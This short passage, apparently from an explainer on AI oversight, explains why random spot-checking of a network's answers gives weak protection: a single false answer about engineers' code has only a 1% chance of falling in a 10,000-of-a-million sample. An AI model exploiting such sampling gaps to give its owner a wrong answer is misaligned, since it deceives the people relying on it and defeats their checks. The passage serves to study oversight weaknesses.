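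Random sampling also gives weak protection against a single false answer. Suppose there are a million new questions, one of which is about the engineers' code, and people answer 10,000 of them. Their sample has a 1% chance of including that question. If it doesn't, the final network could match people's answers on the whole sample and still give the wrong code to the owner.
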